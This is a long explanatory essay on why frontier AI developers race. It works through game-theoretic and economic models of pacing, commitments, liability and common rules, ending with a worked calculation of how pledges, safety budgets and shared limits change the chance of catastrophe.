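# Governance mechanisms to offset competitive pressure on frontier AI developers

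## Why AI developers race and what could change their incentives

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable in the world. In late 2026 these include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (through its Google DeepMind division), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies are catching up, partly with models that anyone can download. All of these companies compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investors' money, and a better model helps with each.

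Moving fast also creates dangers that fall partly on people outside the company. A model that goes on sale before its developer has tested it properly may help someone break into computer networks, or may act in ways its developer never intended. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore doesn't take into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that produces sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim bears the harm, and the price of the product does not reflect it. The report also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, staff, funding or lead to a developer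 that is more cautious than its rivals.

Many people inside these companies want more caution than their employers exercise. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the statement, each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Signing a statement takes little sacrifice, however, and a leading company has its own reasons to favor a slowdown that binds everyone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint that September. Anthropic's delay of its first version of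 Claude is somewhat stronger evidence of a desire for caution. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had held the model back for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

### Two developers and four outcomes

An invented example shows why a company might go faster than it would like. Two developers, Alpha and Beta, are each about to finish a new model. Each can either complete its safety tests before release ("careful") or release at once ("fast"). The numbers below represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its share of the harm from any disaster, and higher numbers are better.

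| | Beta is careful | Beta is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is careful | Alpha 3, Beta 3 | Alpha 0, Beta 4 |
| Alpha is fast | Alpha 4, Beta 0 | Alpha 1, Beta 1 |

If Beta is careful, Alpha gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because it reaches the customers first. If Beta is fast, Alpha gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So Alpha does better by being fast whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. Both go fast and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down or adds safeguards while its rivals remain free not to, earns 0, the worst payoff in the table.

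Suppose large customers refuse to buy from a developer that skipped tests its rival completed. This lowers the payoff for being fast against a careful rival from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Alpha now does better by being careful if Beta is careful (3 instead of 2), but still does better by being fast if Beta is fast. The game has become a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes in which the developers are either both careful or both fast. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If Alpha thinks Beta will be careful with probability *p*, Alpha's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from being fast. Being careful has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half.

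A penalty can make caution the better choice whatever the rival does, so Alpha no longer needs to trust Beta. If any developer that goes fast in the original table is fined 2, speed brings 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while caution still brings 3 and 0. With these numbers, any fine above 1 is enough. Protecting the cautious developer does less. If the original table changes only in that the payoff for being careful alone rises from 0 to 2, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, and the likely result is one careful company and one fast one.

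Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, generalized this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other side will cooperate (*p* in the example), a higher value for joint caution (the 3), a smaller loss from being careful alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 4), and a worse result when everybody defects (the 1). They also argued that drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces already make them pay for more of the harm that unsafe products do. They thought these forces were weaker in AI, partly because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is.

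Researchers dispute how well the table fits the real contest. Askell and colleagues warned that the advantage of being first may be weak, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also warned that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward caution and retaliate against a breach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a similar table, in which only the order of the numbers matters, and then rejects it on the grounds that racing increases the danger to the racer itself and makes the opponent more likely to race too.

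*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if a player thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. On this view, the remaining difficulty is verifying that the other side has stopped. The calculation assumes that the player counts everyone's losses. A developer that counts only its own will consider disaster less bad, so the chance of it must be higher before caution becomes the better choice. It is also possible that both players prefer racing. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get higher payoffs in each round than two safe ones. Joint caution gives a higher overall payoff only when the maximum risk a player can build up over the race exceeds about 13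 percent.

### What competition does reward

Competition also encourages some kinds of safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observed that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so competing developers have a strong incentive to work on the problem. The same is true of most frequent faults that annoy buyers or cost them money. Competition gives developers less incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, because buyers cannot see that one has become less likely and much of the damage would fall on other people.

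*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reached a compatible result with a model of a supply chain. Competition among firms that build products on a language model generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are mostly suppliers of this kind.

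Amodei is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described a "Race to the Top", in which one company attracts recruits by adopting a responsible practice and rivals copy the practice to keep their staff. He conceded that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, but much less plausible for a six-month delay.

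### Growth on investors' money

In the example so far, a developer is a single decision-maker with money in hand. Google and Meta come close to that, since they can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew as start-ups. They sold shares to investors and spent the proceeds on chips and researchers, expecting much higher revenue later.

The price of those shares depends on expected growth. Trout, using figures from the first part of 2025, put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue, and xAI's at $80 billion, about 800 times. If investors eventually value OpenAI at 10 times revenue, a generous figure for a mature company, its revenue must grow 7.5-fold to maintain the $300 billion valuation.

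A start-up that spends more than it earns must also raise more money before its cash runs out. One with $12 billion in the bank and losses of $1 billion a month has a year. If three months of extra testing delay a new product, they use up a quarter of that time, and the founders may then have to seek funding with an older model than their rival's. Trout argued that a start-up that fails to grow as promised can lose its backers, and that it then usually closes or is forced to sell to owners who will push harder for growth. Managers of such a start-up feel the threat of falling behind more vividly than the threat of a rare disaster.

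Developers are also under pressure to grow because they rent much of their computing power from cloud companies and commit to paying for it years ahead. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion in future purchases, nearly thirty times its revenue for the first half of 2026. It owes much of that even if its customers use little, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand, so the company is not in distress, but that money covers little more than a quarter of the purchases. The rest has to come from growth or new investors.

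When an AI developer sells shares to the public, the pressure to race remains, but public investors become a source of it. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted that AI stocks fell in the week after company leaders called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent, which gives many people outside the industry a stake in how fast it moves.

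### The mechanisms

A developer can adopt some countermeasures by itself. Under staged release, it makes a model available in steps, by size, function or group of users, with a check before each step. It can also publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards each capability requires before further training or release. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level of danger until specified safeguards are in place. A framework may contain a competitor clause, which makes a duty depend on what rival developers do. A developer can also set a fixed safety share, the part of its computing power or budget that goes to safety research. Its research share is the part of its computing power that goes to making models more capable.

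Some company structures are meant to limit what investors can demand. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an additional mechanism, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its board.

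Outside evaluators test models or check whether a developer follows its own rules. An embedded evaluator has ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared this role to that of the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called embedding evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

Other mechanisms must involve several developers at once. Companies could agree to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. Competition law complicates such agreements. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety work even when that work is demonstrably beneficial. Governments can go further and impose a common rule that limits every developer in the race.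 They can also make developers liable for harm or, as Trout proposed, require them to insure against catastrophe.

### Three questions for every mechanism

The two-developer example suggests judging each of these by whether it reduces the reward for being first, which is the 4 in the table. If only one company stages its release, the reward stays the same and may go to a rival. A law that makes every developer complete the same tests before release removes part of the reward.

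Governance mechanisms can change a developer's incentives by making it bear more of the harm its speed causes. Liability and fines do this directly, provided that a court or regulator can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. A public benefit corporation's charter is meant to have a similar effect internally, by changing what directors must count as a loss.

Governance mechanisms can also let rivals see that a promise is being kept. Evaluators and published audits can raise Alpha's estimate of *p*, the probability that Beta will be careful. With the payoffs in the original table, a higher estimate doesn't change Alpha's choice in a single round, because Alpha prefers speed even when it is certain that Beta will be careful. The same information can decide the outcome once the payoffs have changed, or once the developers expect to meet again and can respond to a breach.

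### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can identify conditions under which developers would have no incentive to abandon caution, but the results depend on payoffs the modellers choose. Experiments record real choices instead of assuming them, but the participants are usually volunteers playing for small sums. Surveys collect the judgement of experts who have never seen a race of this kind finish. Case records of delayed or withheld AI models involve real companies and money, but there are few, many were written by the companies themselves, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay or withholding.

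A safety framework records what a developer promised but is poor evidence of what it did. Compliance checks address that gap, but in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardised external audits. Where companies disclose their spending, the records could show whether promised resources were provided. Company filings are more reliable on contracts and voting rights than a blog post because false statements in them carry legal penalties, though they also include warnings about risks that may never occur. Laws offer the most direct test of a common rule, but the main ones on frontier AI are so recent that the same report judged it too early to assess in detail their effect on developers' practices or on harm.

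## Mathematical models of racing and stopping

Alpha and Beta each chose once between two options. Real developers can decide how much testing to skip, watch what a rival does and change speed later. Economists and AI researchers have built models that allow for some of this. The researchers usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. Several of the models have more than one equilibrium, as the stag hunt did.

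### How much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

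If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is *ε* more likely to fail. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number exceeds 1.

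In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *µ* measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and *e* measures the enmity between teams. When both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. With two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the danger. A larger *µ* also reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues thought policy could do little to change *µ* but more to reduce enmity, for example through shared technology or joint projects.

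The results are this bleak partly because, in the model, a team with even the slightest lead wins everything. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint.

### Punishing broken commitments

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Two developers must each complete *W* steps. In each round, a developer plays either safe, which costs something and gives a speed of 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and gives a higher speed *s*. Developers earn a small benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The paper models a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else, rather than assuming that developers calculate an equilibrium.

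In a short race, the prize *B* outweighs all other payoffs. Two safe developers share it over *W* rounds, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. Safe play spreads only if it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

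If cutting corners makes development 50 percent faster, players stay safe out of self-interest when the risk is above 78 percent. When it is below 33 percent, they cut corners and earn more by doing so. Han and colleagues called the range between these limits the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but unsafe play takes over anyway. They concluded that regulation helps in the dilemma zone but can do harm when the risk is lower, because it slows useful innovation.

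I would not carry that conclusion over to frontier AI.

Social welfare in the model is the players' average payoff, so a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable as long as the developers profit. If outsiders bear part of the harm, risk-taking stops being desirable at a lower value of *p*, and the dilemma zone is wider than the formula implies.

In a long race, steady income matters more than the prize, and safe play usually prevails. The outcome depends heavily on how players respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which put human players in a similar race, added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

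Regulators rarely know *p* or *s* in advance, so they can't tell whether a race is in the dilemma zone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting each developer choose before the race whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks it loses speed as punishment, imposed either by the other developer, which also slows the punisher, or by an outside institution. A developer that never committed can cut corners without punishment. One strategy is to commit, play safe with a partner who also commits, punish that partner for cheating, and play unsafe against anyone who refuses to commit.

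At low risk, most players decline to commit and take risks openly. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, players who commit and punish dominate, and at higher risk players act safely without commitments. Punishing all unsafe play, whether or not the player had committed, works less well. When punishment is effective and punishers lose little by it, it suppresses risk-taking even where risk-taking benefits the players.

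The penalties in these calculations are severe. In one case a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players commit and then cheat. Han and colleagues suggested legal contracts and damage to a cheat's reputation as practical punishments, but it seems unlikely that either would slow a frontier developer by two-thirds.

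### A moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a regulator. At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

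Assume two equally capable firms are at the threshold, and the hazard rate above it is a constant *λ*. They can pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, or race. If both race, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − *g* than if both pace. A firm gains *α* from its own progress and loses *β* from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing together is better for the firms than pacing together only if this increase in profit growth is more than *λ*.

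If the rival will race whatever happens, the firm can't prevent the rival's progress, so keeping up is worth the full (1 − *g*)*α*, and the firm keeps racing unless the hazard *λ* is higher than that. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), unconditional racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. The reverse holds if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, and both are equilibria at values in between.

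With invented values of *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are hazard rates of 0.05 and 0.2 per year, or roughly a 5 percent and an 18 percent chance of disaster each year. The distance between the limits is (1 − *g*)*β*, so the more one firm's progress hurts another, the more the outcome depends on what the firms expect.

Between the limits, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

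In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to give up its lead by waiting at the threshold while the follower races to catch up. This works only if the technology is not already too far above the threshold. When safety is far behind, a pause means a long period of lost growth during which the danger continues, so the firms keep racing. An agreement that would have held early may therefore fail if developers attempt it late.

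Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favor pacing. Patience also favors pacing if the danger grows as the firms move further above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later years of the race. A start-up that must raise money within a year gives those years less weight.

Fudenberg and Koh assumed that both firms know where the threshold is and how fast it rises. Nobody can measure either with much confidence for frontier AI, and two developers that disagree about them may each think the other has gone too far. In the model, the firms also can't make the threshold rise faster by spending more on safety. On the other hand, they count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society.

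### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer's best internal model may be well ahead of the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh modeled this with a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees only what the firm has deployed, so a firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival notices, where *g* is the speed at which safety advances as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half and the lag is one year, the lead is worth six months of full-speed progress.

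Each firm paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever once it sees the other stop pacing. If the hazard rate is below the lower limit, pacing fails at any lag. Between the two limits, the threat of racing sustains pacing only if the lag is below a critical length. Above the upper limit, pacing can hold at any lag. With the invented values above and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the model's formula gives a critical lag of about eight months at a hazard rate of 0.06 and more than three years at 0.1.

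An embedded evaluator who reports on internal models would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as an example. In their calculation, a model is harmless until it is deployed. If internal use is also dangerous, the formula underestimates the value of early disclosure.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with this kind of preference. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. They keep earning from what they have already built.

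If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point, the extra profit from advancing against a rival that has stopped no longer makes up for the added risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so the firms don't advance the technology past that point in any equilibrium. Competition can still lead them to go further than a monopolist would have.

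Slow detection weakens this reasoning. A firm that stops first makes no further progress while its rival, which hasn't noticed, keeps advancing and creating danger. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, as well as one in which both stop. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm wants the other to stop first, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

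Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is very low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms could both stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, they could still both stop immediately, and if both are willing to stop, they are unlikely to race forever.

Detecting a rival's stop faster can do harm when trust between firms is moderate. A firm that is due to stop can keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and fast detection means that waiting adds little risk. If both firms reason this way, the joint stop collapses. In one numerical example, each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news of a stop takes three units of time on average, but they race to disaster if it takes one. At half a unit, stopping first becomes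 worthwhile because a willing rival will follow so soon. An 8 percent chance is enough to support stopping only because the example is extremely dangerous, with about a 63 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time.

### Speed and safety from one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

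When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The effect of limits on computing power depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could make the outcome less safe. UChicago Harris also described how a government project that puts safety first could encourage private competitors to be more cautious.

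*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger makes firms more willing to hold back. The results differ because firms gain more by holding back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they can wait until safety catches up and the danger disappears. In the preemption model, the winner takes nearly everything and the loser shares the catastrophe, so waiting has little value. Well-designed private liability can still deter unsafe deployment in that model.

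*Racing to Ruin* describes a similar reversal. If the danger persists after both firms stop, a high but constant risk does not help end the race, and raising the risk uniformly prolongs it. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### More competitors

Most of the models imply that more competitors make the race more dangerous. When Han and colleagues added players to their 2019 model, the range of conditions under which self-interest leads developers to act safely shrank and eventually disappeared. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that each added lab raises the threshold for slowing down, without assuming the fixed pool of resources that drives the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

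Armstrong and colleagues found an exception, in which adding teams lowers the risk, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The number of firms also matters less if they can watch each other. The argument for a limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, as long as each sees immediately when another stops. The teams in Armstrong's model and the firms in Bueno de Mesquita's cannot respond to each other in this way. Mergers might therefore improve safety more when monitoring is poor than when it is good.

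### More information

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if every team knows both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. When enmity and *µ* are low, knowing the rival's capability can instead reduce the risk. With both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

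*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the greater danger of public information depends on the assumption that a small lead is decisive. Firms compete harder when they learn they are close and relax when they learn they are far apart. If a small lead only slightly improves the chance of winning, the second effect is stronger and public information makes the race safer.

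The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model use information differently, because they learn what a rival is doing and can respond. A firm has a reason to stop training if it learns that its rival has stopped, but may have a reason to hurry if it learns that the rival is two months behind. The models therefore give clearer support for having evaluators verify conduct than for publishing every developer's capabilities. Even verification can delay stopping when trust is moderate, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped first.

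### Promises without penalties

Han and colleagues found that commitments fail in the dilemma zone unless someone effectively punishes firms that break them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a promise that can hold without a court or regulator, because breaking it starts a race that both firms want to avoid. In this model, joint pacing can last if and only if each firm prefers it to joint racing at every stage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that even a single firm can gain by committing to caution, because its rivals respond by slowing down. But the commitment has to be credible, and a blog post that the firm can later edit is unlikely to make it so.

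The difference comes mainly from how much a developer's speed endangers the developer itself, and from whether rivals can see a breach and respond. When the danger to themselves is high enough, even the players in Han's model act safely without any commitment. A developer that thinks disaster is unlikely, or expects others to bear most of the harm, lacks this reason to keep its word.

Fudenberg and Koh's substitute for a regulator can also endanger everyone outside the two companies, a harm that the firms in their model ignore. The punishment for breaking the promise is an unrestricted race, which exposes outsiders to the danger the promise was supposed to prevent.

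## A worked calculation of pledges, safety budgets and common rules

The effect of a one-sided or broken promise depends on numbers that most race models leave unspecified. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, supplies them. It compares the speed that developers choose when they compete with the speed they would choose together, then calculates what a pledge by one developer, a larger safety budget or an audit would change.

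### The race

The race starts when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Gan calls this interval the "takeoff period". Three developers each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and making models more capable. Each picks a research share at the start and keeps it throughout. Their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do.

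With research shares of 50 percent, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving the shares to 25 percent lengthens it to only about 22 months, because research speed rises with the square root of computing power and a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which can come from using capable models or from training stronger ones. If it happens at any developer, all three lose everything. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In this calculation, a year of research at a 5 percent safety share removes about 64 percent of the later danger. A slower race leaves more time for this knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

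Gan took several inputs from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group supposed that a race between three companies through an 18-month takeoff would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that outside assessors with power to limit each company's risk could lower this to about 40 percent. It gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The 50 and 5 percent shares are Gan's own assumptions.

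### The value of a month

Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff as a cumulative hazard *H*, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. The value of a month, *V*, is how much *H* falls if all developers take one month longer. At research shares of 50 percent, *V* is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. A one-month delay by all developers would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. *V* shrinks as developers slow down, because less danger remains for another month to remove.

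Each developer wants to survive, finish early and lead the market. Each month of delay reduces the value of money by a rate *r*, which Gan set at 0.25 percent. Every surviving developer keeps a fixed sum, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The prize is a share *π* of the industry's total value, and *π* is assumed to be half. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^*κ*. With *κ* = 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

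Under a common rule, all *N* developers finish a month later. The hazard falls by *V*, each loses *r*, and nobody's chance of the prize changes. Each developer gains from the delay if *V* is greater than *r*.

In the next case, each developer decides for itself, but a lottery awards the prize. If one developer delays, only the danger from its own models falls, so the shared hazard drops by *V*/*N*. The developer still loses *r*, so it delays only if *V* > *Nr*. It doesn't count the protection its delay gives its rivals, which is the hazard externality.

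If speed helps win the prize, a developer that delays by a month also sees its chance of winning fall by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected payoff gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. So it delays only if *V*/*N* exceeds *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing threshold, *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three developers, the threshold is 0.25 percent under a common rule and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent without a contest. In the race, it is 0.75 percent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. A month's delay lowers a single racing developer's chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Finishing later reduces the payoff by another 0.25 percent.

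Developers slow down until another month is no longer worth its cost, with these results:

| | Threshold for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | not applicable | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

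Because Gan chose *κ* to make three competing developers settle on 50 percent, the racing row is not a prediction. The calculation measures how strong the reward for being first must be to explain that speed, given the other assumptions.

The common rule in the table is close to a halt, even though Gan derived it from the developers' interests alone. Under the rule, they finish 51 months later and lose about 12 percent of the final value, but their chance of surviving to collect it rises from 25 to 94 percent. By the model's formula, their expected payoff more than triples.

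### A pledge by one developer

Suppose one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent and its two rivals remain free to choose. The rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. A milder pledge achieves only a slightly larger fraction of the full reduction. If one developer cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

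The rivals slow down because they have one fewer serious competitor. Each already expects a larger share of the prize, so extra speed adds proportionally less to its payoff. If the prize were worth less than half of the industry's value, the rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. The developer that slows to 0.06 percent finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1 percent.

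A joint pledge with no enforcement also fails in Gan's model. At the pace of the common rule, if one developer delays another month, the hazard falls by only 0.08 percent and that developer loses 2.75 percent, so each would speed up again. But the developers in the model choose their speed once and can't retaliate, so this result may not hold for companies that watch each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the threat of a renewed race can make both firms keep a promise.

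### A larger safety budget

If a law raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance is 4.1 percent.

The larger budget achieves less than one might expect, partly because safety research has diminishing returns, with five times the computing power producing knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The developers also race faster. With better safety, a month's delay removes less danger, so *V* drops below the racing threshold and they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 46 percent according to the model's formulas. This matches the 29-point reduction that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports for a minimum safety share taken entirely from customers'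 computing power. The faster race undoes about a quarter of the benefit.

That acceleration is probably exaggerated. A developer that puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into research has none left for customers. A real company would lose its revenue, but Gan's developers can accept this because they care only about what they own at the end of the takeoff.

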